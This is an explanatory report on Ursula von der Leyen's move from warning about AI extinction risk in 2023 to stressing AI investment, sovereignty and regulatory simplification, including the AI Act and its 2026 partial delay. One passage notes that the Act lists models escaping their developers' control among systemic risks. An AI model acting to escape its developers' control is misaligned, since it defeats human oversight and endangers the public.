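# Ursula von der Leyen's turn from AI safety to competitiveness and simplification

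## What did von der Leyen say about AI risk in her first term?

In her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, the EU's executive branch, passed on a warning that artificial intelligence could drive humanity extinct. She was in the fourth year of her first term. Commission Presidents have given the address in most Septembers since 2010, and techUK's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2025) describes it as the EU's legislative and policy agenda for the year ahead. In her second term, which began in December 2024, von der Leyen talked about AI mainly in terms of investment, independence from foreign technology and lighter rules, until she returned to its dangers in September 2026. How sharp a change this was depends largely on what she had committed to in 2023.

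Von der Leyen began the AI passage of the speech by listing AI's benefits for healthcare, productivity and climate change. She then told members not to underestimate "the very real threats" and quoted a statement from a group of AI developers and academics: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She added that AI had both civilian and military uses, that it was moving faster than its developers had expected, and that time to guide it responsibly was running short. She did not say how AI might cause extinction or how likely she thought it was.

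The sentence came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. Both had won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose phrase about pacing the frontier von der Leyen adopted in 2026. Meta's leaders did not sign. The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers.

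The text was deliberately short. Experts found it hard to speak up about the most severe risks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, and one plain sentence was supposed to make that easier. It names no policy, which helps to explain how rival companies and their academic critics could all sign it. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, expressed the hope of moving extinction risk into mainstream debate. The plan worked to the extent that von der Leyen read the sentence out in Strasbourg three and a half months later. She may also have heard the case in person, since Altman was due to meet her in the week the statement appeared, according to Curzon's *Digital Leaders Urge Action Against "Risk of Extinction From AI"*.

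Von der Leyen had also raised AI risk three days earlier, in her statement to the G20 summit in New Delhi. She said that even the inventors of AI were asking politicians to regulate it, and called for a global framework that would both protect against "systemic societal risks" and encourage investment in safe AI.

### Guardrails, governance and guiding innovation

Von der Leyen arranged her proposals under these three headings. She put the EU's AI Act under guardrails. Her Commission had proposed the law in 2021, and Parliament and the member states were still negotiating it. She called it "a blueprint for the whole world" and asked them to finish it quickly. She announced no further law to address the danger she had just described.

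On governance, von der Leyen mainly wanted a new international body to report on the risks and benefits of AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations panel that assesses climate science for policymakers. Unlike the IPCC, whose members are governments, it would have included technology companies alongside scientists and independent experts. Digital Watch, in *DW Weekly #128* (2023), traced the idea to a 2018 speech by the French President, Emmanuel Macron. It also considered the EU's global ambitions a little premature, since the AI Act was not yet law and many other countries did not want binding rules. Japan, which chaired the G7 group of rich democracies that year, was drafting voluntary guidelines.

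Under the heading of guiding innovation, von der Leyen announced her only new AI programme of the day, which would give European start-ups time on the EU's public supercomputers to train their models. Mangin, in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*, reported that the plan still had no date. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, said it would cut training times from months or years to days or weeks. Von der Leyen also spoke approvingly of the voluntary safety rules that seven American companies had accepted, and said the Commission would ask AI companies to follow the AI Act's principles before the law took effect.

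Von der Leyen's interest in lighter rules predates her second term by at least a year. She raised competitiveness in the speech's passage on AI, where she called the AI Act the first comprehensive "pro-innovation" AI law. Elsewhere in the speech she promised proposals within a month towards cutting companies' reporting duties by 25 percent, and said that an independent board would check every new law for its effect on competitiveness. She urged Parliament to agree quickly on a fund for technologies that included AI. She also announced that she had asked Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, for a report on Europe's competitiveness.

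### How people received the speech

The speech gave people who feared extinction from AI the most prominent endorsement the EU could offer, but they made little of it. One sympathiser, who copied out the passage for others with the same worries, was surprised by its attention to risk. Eight days after the speech, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, published a long statement titled *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). It credited the EU with strengthening its draft law but did not mention the speech. Bengio wrote there that governments had shown "great openness to dialogue" and had to keep acting quickly. The psychologist Gary Marcus was more critical, complaining of much talk, many photo opportunities and too little action.

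The institute's demands went much further than von der Leyen's proposals, which were a scientific panel and the completion of a law already under negotiation. The institute wanted companies to register large accumulations of computing power, auditors to examine powerful systems, and governments to license those systems only after the developers had proved them safe. Its director, Anthony Aguirre, said leaders needed the legal and technical means to halt development when it became dangerous. A commentary in European Business Review set von der Leyen's quotation beside Amazon's decision, twelve days after the speech, to invest $4 billion in Anthropic.

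In *Our reaction to Ursula von der Leyen's State of the European Union* (2023), Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, director of the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, praised the plans to cut bureaucracy and the choice of Draghi. Her only complaint about the address was its "pessimistic portrayal of AI".

Some critics of the industry objected for the opposite reason. They thought von der Leyen was repeating the companies' message. Daniela Tafani, an Italian philosopher, sent the passage to a mailing list under the title *La Presidente von der Leyen e il "rischio di estinzione da IA"* and called it a textbook case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Kayser-Bril (2026) argued more fully, in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, that AI companies talk about future catastrophe to draw attention away from harms people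 already suffer, such as discrimination and deepfakes. As evidence, Kayser-Bril pointed out that the Commission's 2021 documents did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI, and that von der Leyen praised the American companies' voluntary rules moments after quoting their leaders.

The vocabulary did change between 2021 and 2023, but the rest of Kayser-Bril's argument is weaker. University professors as well as chief executives signed the sentence, and the campaigners who took it most seriously were asking for licences and audits, which no company trying to escape regulation would propose. Von der Leyen used the warning to press for quick adoption of a binding law. Kayser-Bril also wrote that she pushed to water down the AI Act "a few months later", but her Commission proposed its amendments in November 2025, more than two years after the speech.

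### The remarks at Bletchley Park

Von der Leyen gave a more detailed account of AI safety on 2 November 2023, at a summit that the British Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, held at Bletchley Park. She said that she did not know how close anyone was to machines that could reason, and she drew lessons from older technologies. She said the history of nuclear physics, which led to both power stations and the bomb, showed that scientists must be independent and free to call out risks. Aviation, she said, had become safe because the industry publishes and investigates its errors, and in cybersecurity, organisations that share warnings quickly can stop an attack from spreading. She added that nobody can test a complex algorithm exhaustively, so developers have to be ready to act fast when something goes wrong, both before and after a model goes on sale.

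From these lessons she built a framework with four pillars:

- Independent scientists would evaluate AI systems, with public funding and access to the best supercomputers.
- Countries would agree on procedures and standards for testing AI safety.
- Every significant incident that came from an error or from misuse would lead to a report and a follow-up.
- An international alert system would pass on warnings from "trusted flaggers", meaning sources with a recognised standing to raise the alarm.

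Von der Leyen said a developer's responsibility should increase with its model's capability and risk. Companies could regulate themselves up to a point, but public authorities needed binding rules and the power to intervene. She said a European AI Office, which negotiators on the AI Act were discussing, could oversee the most advanced models, help develop tests for them, act on alerts and enforce common rules in all 27 member states. It would also work with the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had just set up.

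Von der Leyen's Bletchley remarks were more useful than the September quotation to anyone worried about extinction, because she named an authority, gave it tasks and said which developers it should watch. The word "extinction" does not occur in the prepared text. She also kept the economic message, saying that guardrails on a motorway "are not barriers" and that the AI Act should support innovation and regulate only the high risks.

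That autumn she and the other G7 leaders also adopted principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) presented the code as an international complement to the binding AI Act.

### Who decides, and what the AI Act covers

Von der Leyen could not enact any of this alone. A Commission President sets the Commission's priorities and steers its proposals, and in almost every field only the Commission can propose an EU law. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, can then amend the proposal, and it becomes law only if both agree on the same text.

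The AI Act took years to become law. *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2024) dates the Commission's proposal to April 2021, the Council's position to December 2022, Parliament's position to June 2023, and the political deal between the Council and Parliament to 9 December 2023. In her statement on the deal, von der Leyen called it "a historic moment" and spoke first of AI's potential benefits for the economy and society. The Act became law in 2024.

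A Commission President can act more freely once a law exists. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so von der Leyen can set its priorities and influence how firmly it deals with companies, within the limits of the AI Act. She needs the agreement of Parliament and the Council to weaken or postpone the Act, as she did to pass it.

The negotiations also widened the law's scope. The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with particular uses of AI and had no chapter on general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the draft changed significantly in June 2023 because of the spread of generative AI, according to a short legal note, *AI Act: Political Agreement Reached*. The final Act has one set of duties for particular uses of AI and another for general-purpose models.

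One track covers high-risk AI systems, which are used where mistakes can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, gives the example of software that sorts job applicants' CVs. The law regulates this software because a rejected applicant often cannot find out why the system made its choice or whether the choice was fair. The maker has to manage the software's risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The law bans practices that are too harmful to allow even with these safeguards, such as social scoring.

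The other track covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. One example is GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT in 2023. Here the duties fall on the model's developer, whatever its customers do with the model. All these developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models have further duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk, the risk of large-scale harm. They must test their models for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. If a recruitment firm builds a CV-sorter on GPT-4, the firm is responsible for the sorter under the high-risk rules, and OpenAI is responsible for GPT-4 under the general-purpose rules.

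The extinction warning relates to the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, specifically the duties on systemic risk. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, said that the extinction risk in von der Leyen's speech "thankfully doesn't appear in the AI Act". CEPS objected that people who give the far future the same weight as the present will let one remote catastrophe override every other goal, including the progress AI could bring against climate change or the next pandemic. CEPS was right that the Act does not mention extinction. But the Act's preamble lists help with chemical and biological weapons and models escaping their developers' control among the systemic risks, and the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction risk usually have these dangers in mind.

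High-risk duties are also somewhat relevant to large accidents, since they cover AI safety components in critical infrastructure such as transport. But they do not govern how a company trains or tests a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models. The high-risk duties and the frontier-model duties also start on different dates, so the EU can postpone the rules for CV-sorting software without changing a frontier developer's duties.

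## What did she promise on AI after the Draghi report?

Von der Leyen had set out most of her second-term plans for AI before Mario Draghi delivered his report on Europe's competitiveness. She published her political guidelines, *Europe's Choice* (2024), on 18 July, while seeking re-election by the European Parliament. She wrote that Europe was already leading the way on making AI safer and tackling its misuse, and that it now had to concentrate on "becoming a global leader in AI innovation".

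In the guidelines, she promised to expand her 2023 offer of supercomputer time for start-ups into a network of "AI Factories" within 100 days. She also planned a strategy called Apply AI, to get companies and public services to use the technology, and a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, does. Every commissioner would have to cut red tape. She did not suggest reopening the AI Act, and promised that on digital law in general she would start by implementing and enforcing what the EU had just passed. She mentioned Draghi's report only as "upcoming" work she would draw on.

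### Draghi's diagnosis

Draghi published the report on 9 September 2024. He argued that the EU had fallen behind the United States mainly because its productivity had grown more slowly, and that technology explained most of the difference. Only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European. Since 2017, the United States had produced about 70 percent of foundation models, the large models that other AI products rely on, and three American companies held more than 65 percent of Europe's cloud market. He estimated that Europe needed an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year, more than 4 percent of its economic output. He wanted more computing power for training AI models and a coordinated effort to use AI in industries such as cars, energy and medicines.

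Draghi also blamed regulation. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He thought the EU too often imposed rules on companies in advance to prevent harms that might never happen. His example was the AI Act's systemic-risk duties, which apply to general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Some leading models had already passed that threshold.

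Draghi complained that national authorities applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, inconsistently, which raised companies' costs and made it harder to assemble large datasets for training AI. He called the aims of both the GDPR and the AI Act commendable and asked for simpler, more consistent rules, not repeal. A year later, however, he called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules.

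Draghi's report gave von der Leyen figures, urgency and a respected ally for a policy she had already chosen. It also argued that the AI Act itself might be holding Europe back, which her guidelines had not done.

### The programme from 2025 to 2026

On 29 January 2025, the Commission turned Draghi's recommendations into a plan, the Competitiveness Compass. The Commission promised to cut administrative burdens by at least 25 percent for companies, and by at least 35 percent for small and medium-sized ones, before its term ended in 2029. It estimated that this would save €37.5 billion a year. The plan extended von der Leyen's 2023 target from reporting duties to other administrative costs and added the higher target for smaller companies.

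Digital policy was a separate priority in von der Leyen's first term, but the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), found that it now fell largely under "sustainable prosperity and competitiveness". By the end of August 2026, the Commission had announced more than 400 initiatives in all, and EPRS (2026) placed almost half of them under that heading.

Von der Leyen spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, fifteen months after the Bletchley Park summit that began the series. She disagreed that Europe had already lost the AI race to the United States and China, saying it was "far from being over". She argued that Europe could compete by applying AI to its industries, which had specialised data and know-how.

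She then launched InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories (European Commission, *State of the Union 2025 Timeline*, 2025). Private investors had said they would spend about €150 billion of the total, and von der Leyen offered to add €50 billion. She compared the gigafactories to CERN, where scientists share equipment that none of them could afford alone.

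In Paris, von der Leyen said that AI had to be safe and needed people's confidence, and she defended the AI Act for giving companies one set of rules instead of 27. But she then promised to cut red tape, and she announced nothing comparable to the incident reports and international alerts she had proposed at Bletchley.

On the day of the Paris speech, the Commission adopted its work programme for 2025, which listed the AI liability directive for withdrawal. Von der Leyen's first Commission had proposed this law in 2022 to help people who sue over harm from AI. A claimant usually has to prove that a company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is difficult when only the company knows how its system works. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed the causal link.

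The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the member states. Axel Voss, the German member of Parliament in charge of the file, objected that the withdrawal would benefit big technology companies. Victims could still use the EU's product liability law, which the EU had updated in 2024 to cover defective software. But that law deals mainly with injury and damage to property or data, and would not help someone whom a recruitment system had unfairly rejected. The withdrawal is stronger evidence of a turn than the Paris speech, because the Commission gave up a protection it had proposed itself.

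On 9 April 2025 the Commission gathered its AI measures into the AI Continent Action Plan. It set targets of at least 13 AI factories, up to five gigafactories and a tripling of data-centre capacity within five to seven years. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones* lists the plan's five parts as infrastructure, data, talent, adoption and trustworthy AI. The main new measure on rules was a help desk for companies that had to comply with the AI Act.

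The Commission launched the Apply AI strategy, which von der Leyen had promised in her guidelines, on 8 October 2025, with about €1 billion to encourage the use of AI in industry and public services. Only 13.5 percent of European companies had used AI in 2024. The Commission wanted organisations to adopt an "AI first" habit of considering AI whenever they had a problem to solve. European Interest's *Commission launches two ambitious AI strategies* quotes von der Leyen as saying that adoption "needs to be widespread" and that the Commission could speed it up. She added that putting AI first also meant putting safety first.

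On the same occasion, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, opened the AI Act help desk and launched an online tool that companies can use to check which duties apply to them. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*, she also presented a separate strategy for AI in science, which took up the CERN idea.

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a technological sovereignty package to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. It contained two proposed laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, along with a strategy for open-source software and a plan for using AI in the energy system. Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026) notes that the chips law would limit the time for permits to 12 months.

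The sums were an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud services, AI and gigafactories. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that these were mostly targets for money the EU hoped to attract. The cloud and AI law again aimed to triple data-centre capacity in "five to seven years" (Chandler, *EU Unveils Tech Sovereignty Package and Chips Act 2.0*, 2026), the same period the Commission had given 14 months earlier.

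### The 2025 State of the Union address

Von der Leyen gave the *State of the Union 2025 Address*, her first of the new term, on 10 September 2025. It includes two short paragraphs on AI within a longer argument about Europe's independence. She told Parliament that a European AI "is essential for our future independence" and would help power everything from healthcare to defence. She promised a law on cloud and AI development, praised private companies' response to the gigafactories, and said she would meet technology executives that day to receive their pledge to invest in Europe.

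Only one of her three headings from 2023, guiding innovation, remained. She did not mention extinction, the testing of advanced models or an international scientific panel. She did not mention the AI Act either, although Heise's *Resilience 2.0* wrongly lists it among the laws she named.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. The AI Act was already law, so she no longer needed to urge Parliament to finish it, and the United Nations General Assembly had voted two weeks before the speech to create a scientific panel on AI. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models had started to apply on 2 August. If she had wanted to talk about AI safety, she could have presented these duties as an achievement and explained how the AI Office would use them.

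Von der Leyen was still concerned about the dangers of technology in general. She condemned social media algorithms that "prey on children's vulnerabilities" and announced a panel of experts to advise her on age limits. After a trade deal with the United States, she also insisted that Europe would set its own digital rules.

### The claim about human reasoning

At a conference on the EU budget on 20 May 2025, von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and "now we expect this to happen already next year". She concluded that the next seven-year budget had to be flexible because nobody could foresee where innovation would lead. She had declined to guess at Bletchley but now gave a date, without defining human reasoning or discussing what its arrival would mean for safety.

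When researchers asked for the evidence, the Commission replied that it had relied on its staff's professional knowledge and a literature review. The sources it disclosed included statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. In November 2025 a group of scientists published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the claim. They described the executives' statements as marketing driven by profit and ideology, and thought that repeating them damaged the Commission's credibility.

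The scientists had good reason to object to the sources, because a forecast meant to shape a seven-year budget needs better support than the opinions of people who sell AI models and chips. But their commercial interest did not make the forecast wrong, and AI's progress in 2026 has been much closer to it than to the old date of 2050. Von der Leyen had also relied on Amodei and Altman in 2023, when she quoted the extinction statement about the danger of AI. In 2025 she trusted AI executives' predictions about its speed, but used them only to argue about spending.

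### What the Commission had delivered by December 2026

By April 2026 the EU had 19 AI factories attached to its supercomputers, more than the 13 it had planned. It also had 13 smaller "antennas" to give other regions access. Researchers and start-ups can use the factories to develop models.

By early December 2026, the Commission had not chosen any gigafactories, and nobody had built one. Companies had shown early interest, and The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* counted 76 responses covering 60 sites in 16 member states. The formal competition, for up to seven gigafactories, opened only on 30 July 2026, almost 18 months after the Paris speech. According to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, each site would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, making it about four times as powerful as the largest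 data centres now running in the EU.

The organisers then postponed the deadline, first from 12 November to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived. According to the *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, the deadline for one part of the competition is now 4 February 2027, so that member states can finish their budget procedures. The deadline for the other part is 30 December 2026, to give bidders more time. Decisions are expected in early 2027 and construction later that year, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). A manager at České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company that wants to bid, complained in Sedlák's *Sliby vs. realita* that another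 unexpected delay did not look very professional.

The public money has shrunk as well. In place of the €20 billion fund announced in Paris, Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies*, describes a plan worth about €30 billion in total:

- The EU would pay roughly €5 billion. It can commit only €1 billion of this now, and the rest depends on the next EU budget, which member states are still negotiating.
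- National governments would pay another €5 billion.
- Private investors would pay about €20 billion, and companies would also cover all the running costs.

Even the €1 billion is a promise by the EU and the member states to buy computing time once a gigafactory is running, not a construction grant, and the companies have to finance the building first. The EU's share may not exceed 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). The European Commission had described the finances more confidently a year earlier, when its *One year of The Draghi Report* (2025) listed €200 billion for AI, and €20 billion for gigafactories, among "tangible results".

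Von der Leyen told Parliament in her *State of the Union 2026 Address* that 12 omnibus proposals "are reducing the administrative burden by around €17 billion a year", a little under half of the 2029 target. The European Commission's *From promise to progress* (2026), published with the speech, shows that only three of the 12 packages had become law and that Parliament and the Council had partly agreed three more. A large part of the €17 billion is therefore an estimate of what companies would save if the remaining proposals passed. The Commission's estimate had also risen earlier as it made more proposals, from €8.4 billion for six packages to about €12 billion for ten. The total covers industries from cars to chemicals, so the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed part of the AI Act, accounts for only some of it.

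### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Critics doubt that the programme has made Europe less dependent on American technology, or that the gigafactories will do so soon. The gigafactories' chips would come from abroad, and the Commission has signed preliminary agreements with the American companies Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm.

The gigafactories' customers may be American too. Open Future found that the tender allows the largest global cloud companies to become a gigafactory's main early customers, and that the services they run there may fall outside the tender's sovereignty conditions. The tender allows such customers because a gigafactory costs at least €4–5 billion, and European companies may not buy enough computing time at first to pay for it. Open Future also questioned whether European companies and researchers will need computing centres of this size at all. KI Bundesverband (2026), the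 German AI industry association, had asked in March for stricter rules that would bar any consortium controlled by a non-European cloud giant.

Commission officials told Bertuzzi that they wanted to build up Europe's own capacity but also needed "to do some AI right now". This is a reasonable argument for buying Nvidia chips, since Europe has no equivalent product and a European operator could still decide who uses the machines. It is less convincing for the cloud companies, whose hold on the European market was one of Draghi's main complaints. The tender does require bidders who rely on a few large customers to show how they will find others over time. Fabian Zuleeg and Janis Emmanouilidis of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, had warned of a "rhetoric-action gap" in *The Progress Illusion in the State of the Union* (2025), their response to that year's address. They were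 writing about von der Leyen's whole agenda, but the warning fits the gigafactories so far.

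## Why was part of the AI Act delayed, and who objected?

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties on high-risk AI systems. The postponement became law on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties were due to start. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed were late. Digital rights groups thought the Commission was giving in to the technology industry. The standards were late, but that doesn't explain the other cuts the Commission proposed at the same time.

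### The campaign for a pause

On 3 July 2025, the heads of large European companies published an open letter asking von der Leyen to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition, organised it. Kroet (2025), in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, counted more than 40 companies. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* gives the full list of 50 names, including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and a few industry associations. None of the big American technology companies signed. Two of the signatories, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, develop general-purpose models, so they were asking to delay rules on their own products.

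The executives wanted the pause to cover both the duties for general-purpose models, due to start a month later, and the high-risk duties, due in August 2026. They accepted the Act's aims but complained of "unclear, overlapping, and increasingly complex EU regulations". They also pointed out that the code of practice meant to help model developers comply had still not been published.

The Commission rejected a pause the next day. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, because the deadlines were set in law. Several EU governments had also been pressing for a pause, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025).

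The refusal was less firm than it sounded. In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), Regnier also mentioned a simplification omnibus due later that year. A journalist then raised an interview that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had given that week. Virkkunen had said that a decision on a pause would depend on the standards, and that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were finished. Regnier replied that the standards "will be ready when they will be ready".

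The *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), sent to the Commission on 9 July, opposed any attempt to delay or reopen the law and called for the Commission to concentrate on enforcing the existing rules. The digital rights network EDRi published the letter and counted 52 signatories. Open Future lists the consumer organisation BEUC and the digital rights group CDT Europe among them.

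Mario Draghi also called for a delay on 16 September, at a conference in Brussels where von der Leyen had just spoken. In *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), he asked the EU to pause the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks", which was less than the executives had asked for. He said the Act's first bans had caused no major complications, and that most major developers had signed the code of practice for general-purpose models, which had clarified their responsibilities.

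Six days later a Commission official, Yvo Volman, told members of Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was not being considered, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). This ruled out the executives' request but not Draghi's, and two months later the Commission proposed something close to what Draghi wanted.

### From proposal to law

The proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was part of a larger package that would also amend the GDPR and other digital laws. Most importantly, it would make the start of the high-risk duties depend on harmonised standards.

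These standards turn general legal duties into technical instructions. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and open to human oversight, but it does not specify how to test for either. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. Without a standard, the company has the same duties but must design its own tests and defend them if a regulator asks.

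Under the proposal, the Commission would have decided when enough standards or other forms of help were available. The duties would have started six months after that decision for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and 12 months after it for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys. Each group also had a final date by which the duties would start even without that decision.

Tying the start of the duties to the standards would have spared companies from complying before they had instructions, and would have let the duties start early if the standards came early. But companies could not have planned for an unknown date, and the Commission would have controlled the timing. Parliament and the Council dropped the link and kept only the final dates.

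| Duties | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission's decision, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the Commission's decision, or 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |

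The other transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, began on 2 August 2026 as planned.

Negotiators had expected to finish in late April 2026 but disagreed about AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a deal on 7 May. Von der Leyen welcomed it the same day in a post quoted by 150sec, saying it would give European AI "a simple, innovation-friendly environment" and that the EU was also "strengthening protections for our citizens".

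Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. They signed it on 8 July, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026). The process took about eight months, compared with more than three years for the AI Act itself.

### What the delay means for a CV-screening tool

The delay affects, for example, software that ranks job applicants' CVs. Under the original timetable, its maker had to meet the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. From the same date, an employer using the software had to follow the maker's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it and tell applicants that it was in use. Both now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months longer.

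For some tools the effect will last much longer, because the AI Act largely exempts older systems. If a high-risk system is on sale before the start date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Under the original dates, a company that first sells a CV-screener in March 2027 would have had to comply immediately. Under the new ones, it can keep selling the product to private employers after December 2027 without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

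This exemption was in the original Act, but the delay lets another 16 months' worth of products qualify for it. Software changes often, so many of these products will probably lose the exemption before long. Until then, rejected applicants can rely on anti-discrimination law and the GDPR, and the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work has applied since February 2025. But they lack the safeguards that the EU wrote because it considered the existing laws insufficient.

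### What else changed

The omnibus also made permanent changes to the AI Act:

- **New bans.** Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material because their makers have not taken reasonable precautions.
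- **Machinery.** AI in industrial machines moves out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028.
- **Safety components.** A narrower definition excludes AI that only improves a product's convenience or performance, so fewer products will count as high-risk.
- **Staff training.** Companies once had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding.
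- **Sensitive data.** More companies may use data on matters such as ethnicity or health to find and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary.
- **Mid-sized companies.** Some of the concessions for small companies, including lower maximum fines, now extend to somewhat larger ones.

Parliament and the Council added the bans and the machinery exemption during the negotiations. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the Commission had not proposed to amend the machinery law. So the protections von der Leyen praised in May came mostly from Parliament and the Council rather than her Commission, as did one of the largest exemptions for industry.

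The omnibus barely changed the rules for general-purpose models. The duties that had applied since August 2025, including those on systemic risk, stayed in place. The Commission's power to fine developers began on 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled.

The omnibus even strengthened the AI Office. With some exceptions, the office alone now supervises AI within the largest online platforms and search engines, and applications that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect these companies' premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of their average daily turnover.

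The delay did little to weaken the EU's defences against the extinction risk that von der Leyen raised in 2023, because the rules for general-purpose models stayed in place. Broader safety suffers most in critical infrastructure, where the duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027.

### The objections

The Commission maintains that simplification is not deregulation. Finance Connect quoted Virkkunen as saying the deal would make innovation easier "without lowering the bar on safety". The best argument for her view is that the main high-risk requirements survived. A company that makes CV-screening software will eventually have to do nearly everything the 2024 law required, with better instructions. If companies had been forced to comply without standards, they might have spent a great deal on the wrong tests, and regulators in different countries might have judged the same product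 differently.

Digital rights groups reply that the delay will harm people. In *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (January 2026), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, warned that companies could go on releasing risky systems without the Act's safeguards for at least another year. They also argued that delay gives lobbyists time to weaken the law further, and noted that some were already asking for more. The exemption for older systems strengthens their case, since some products released during the delay may never have to comply.

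Their report also repeats a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology that the delay would postpone the bans on the most dangerous systems, including some uses of emotion recognition and facial recognition. The warning is only partly right, because the original bans stayed in force throughout. But emotion recognition is banned only at work and in education. Most other uses of it are high-risk and will go without the high-risk safeguards until December 2027.

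The groups' most specific complaint was about registration. A company can decide that its system is not high-risk, even in a high-risk field, if the system poses no significant risk of harm. The 2024 Act required the company to enter that system in a public database, so that outsiders could see who was claiming the exception. The Commission proposed to abolish this duty. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now called the result "the biggest, most ridiculous loophole in the AI Act". Parliament and the Council kept the duty and only shortened the registration form.

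Lawyers advising companies have mostly treated the omnibus as a change of timetable. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating it as a broad pause on AI regulation.

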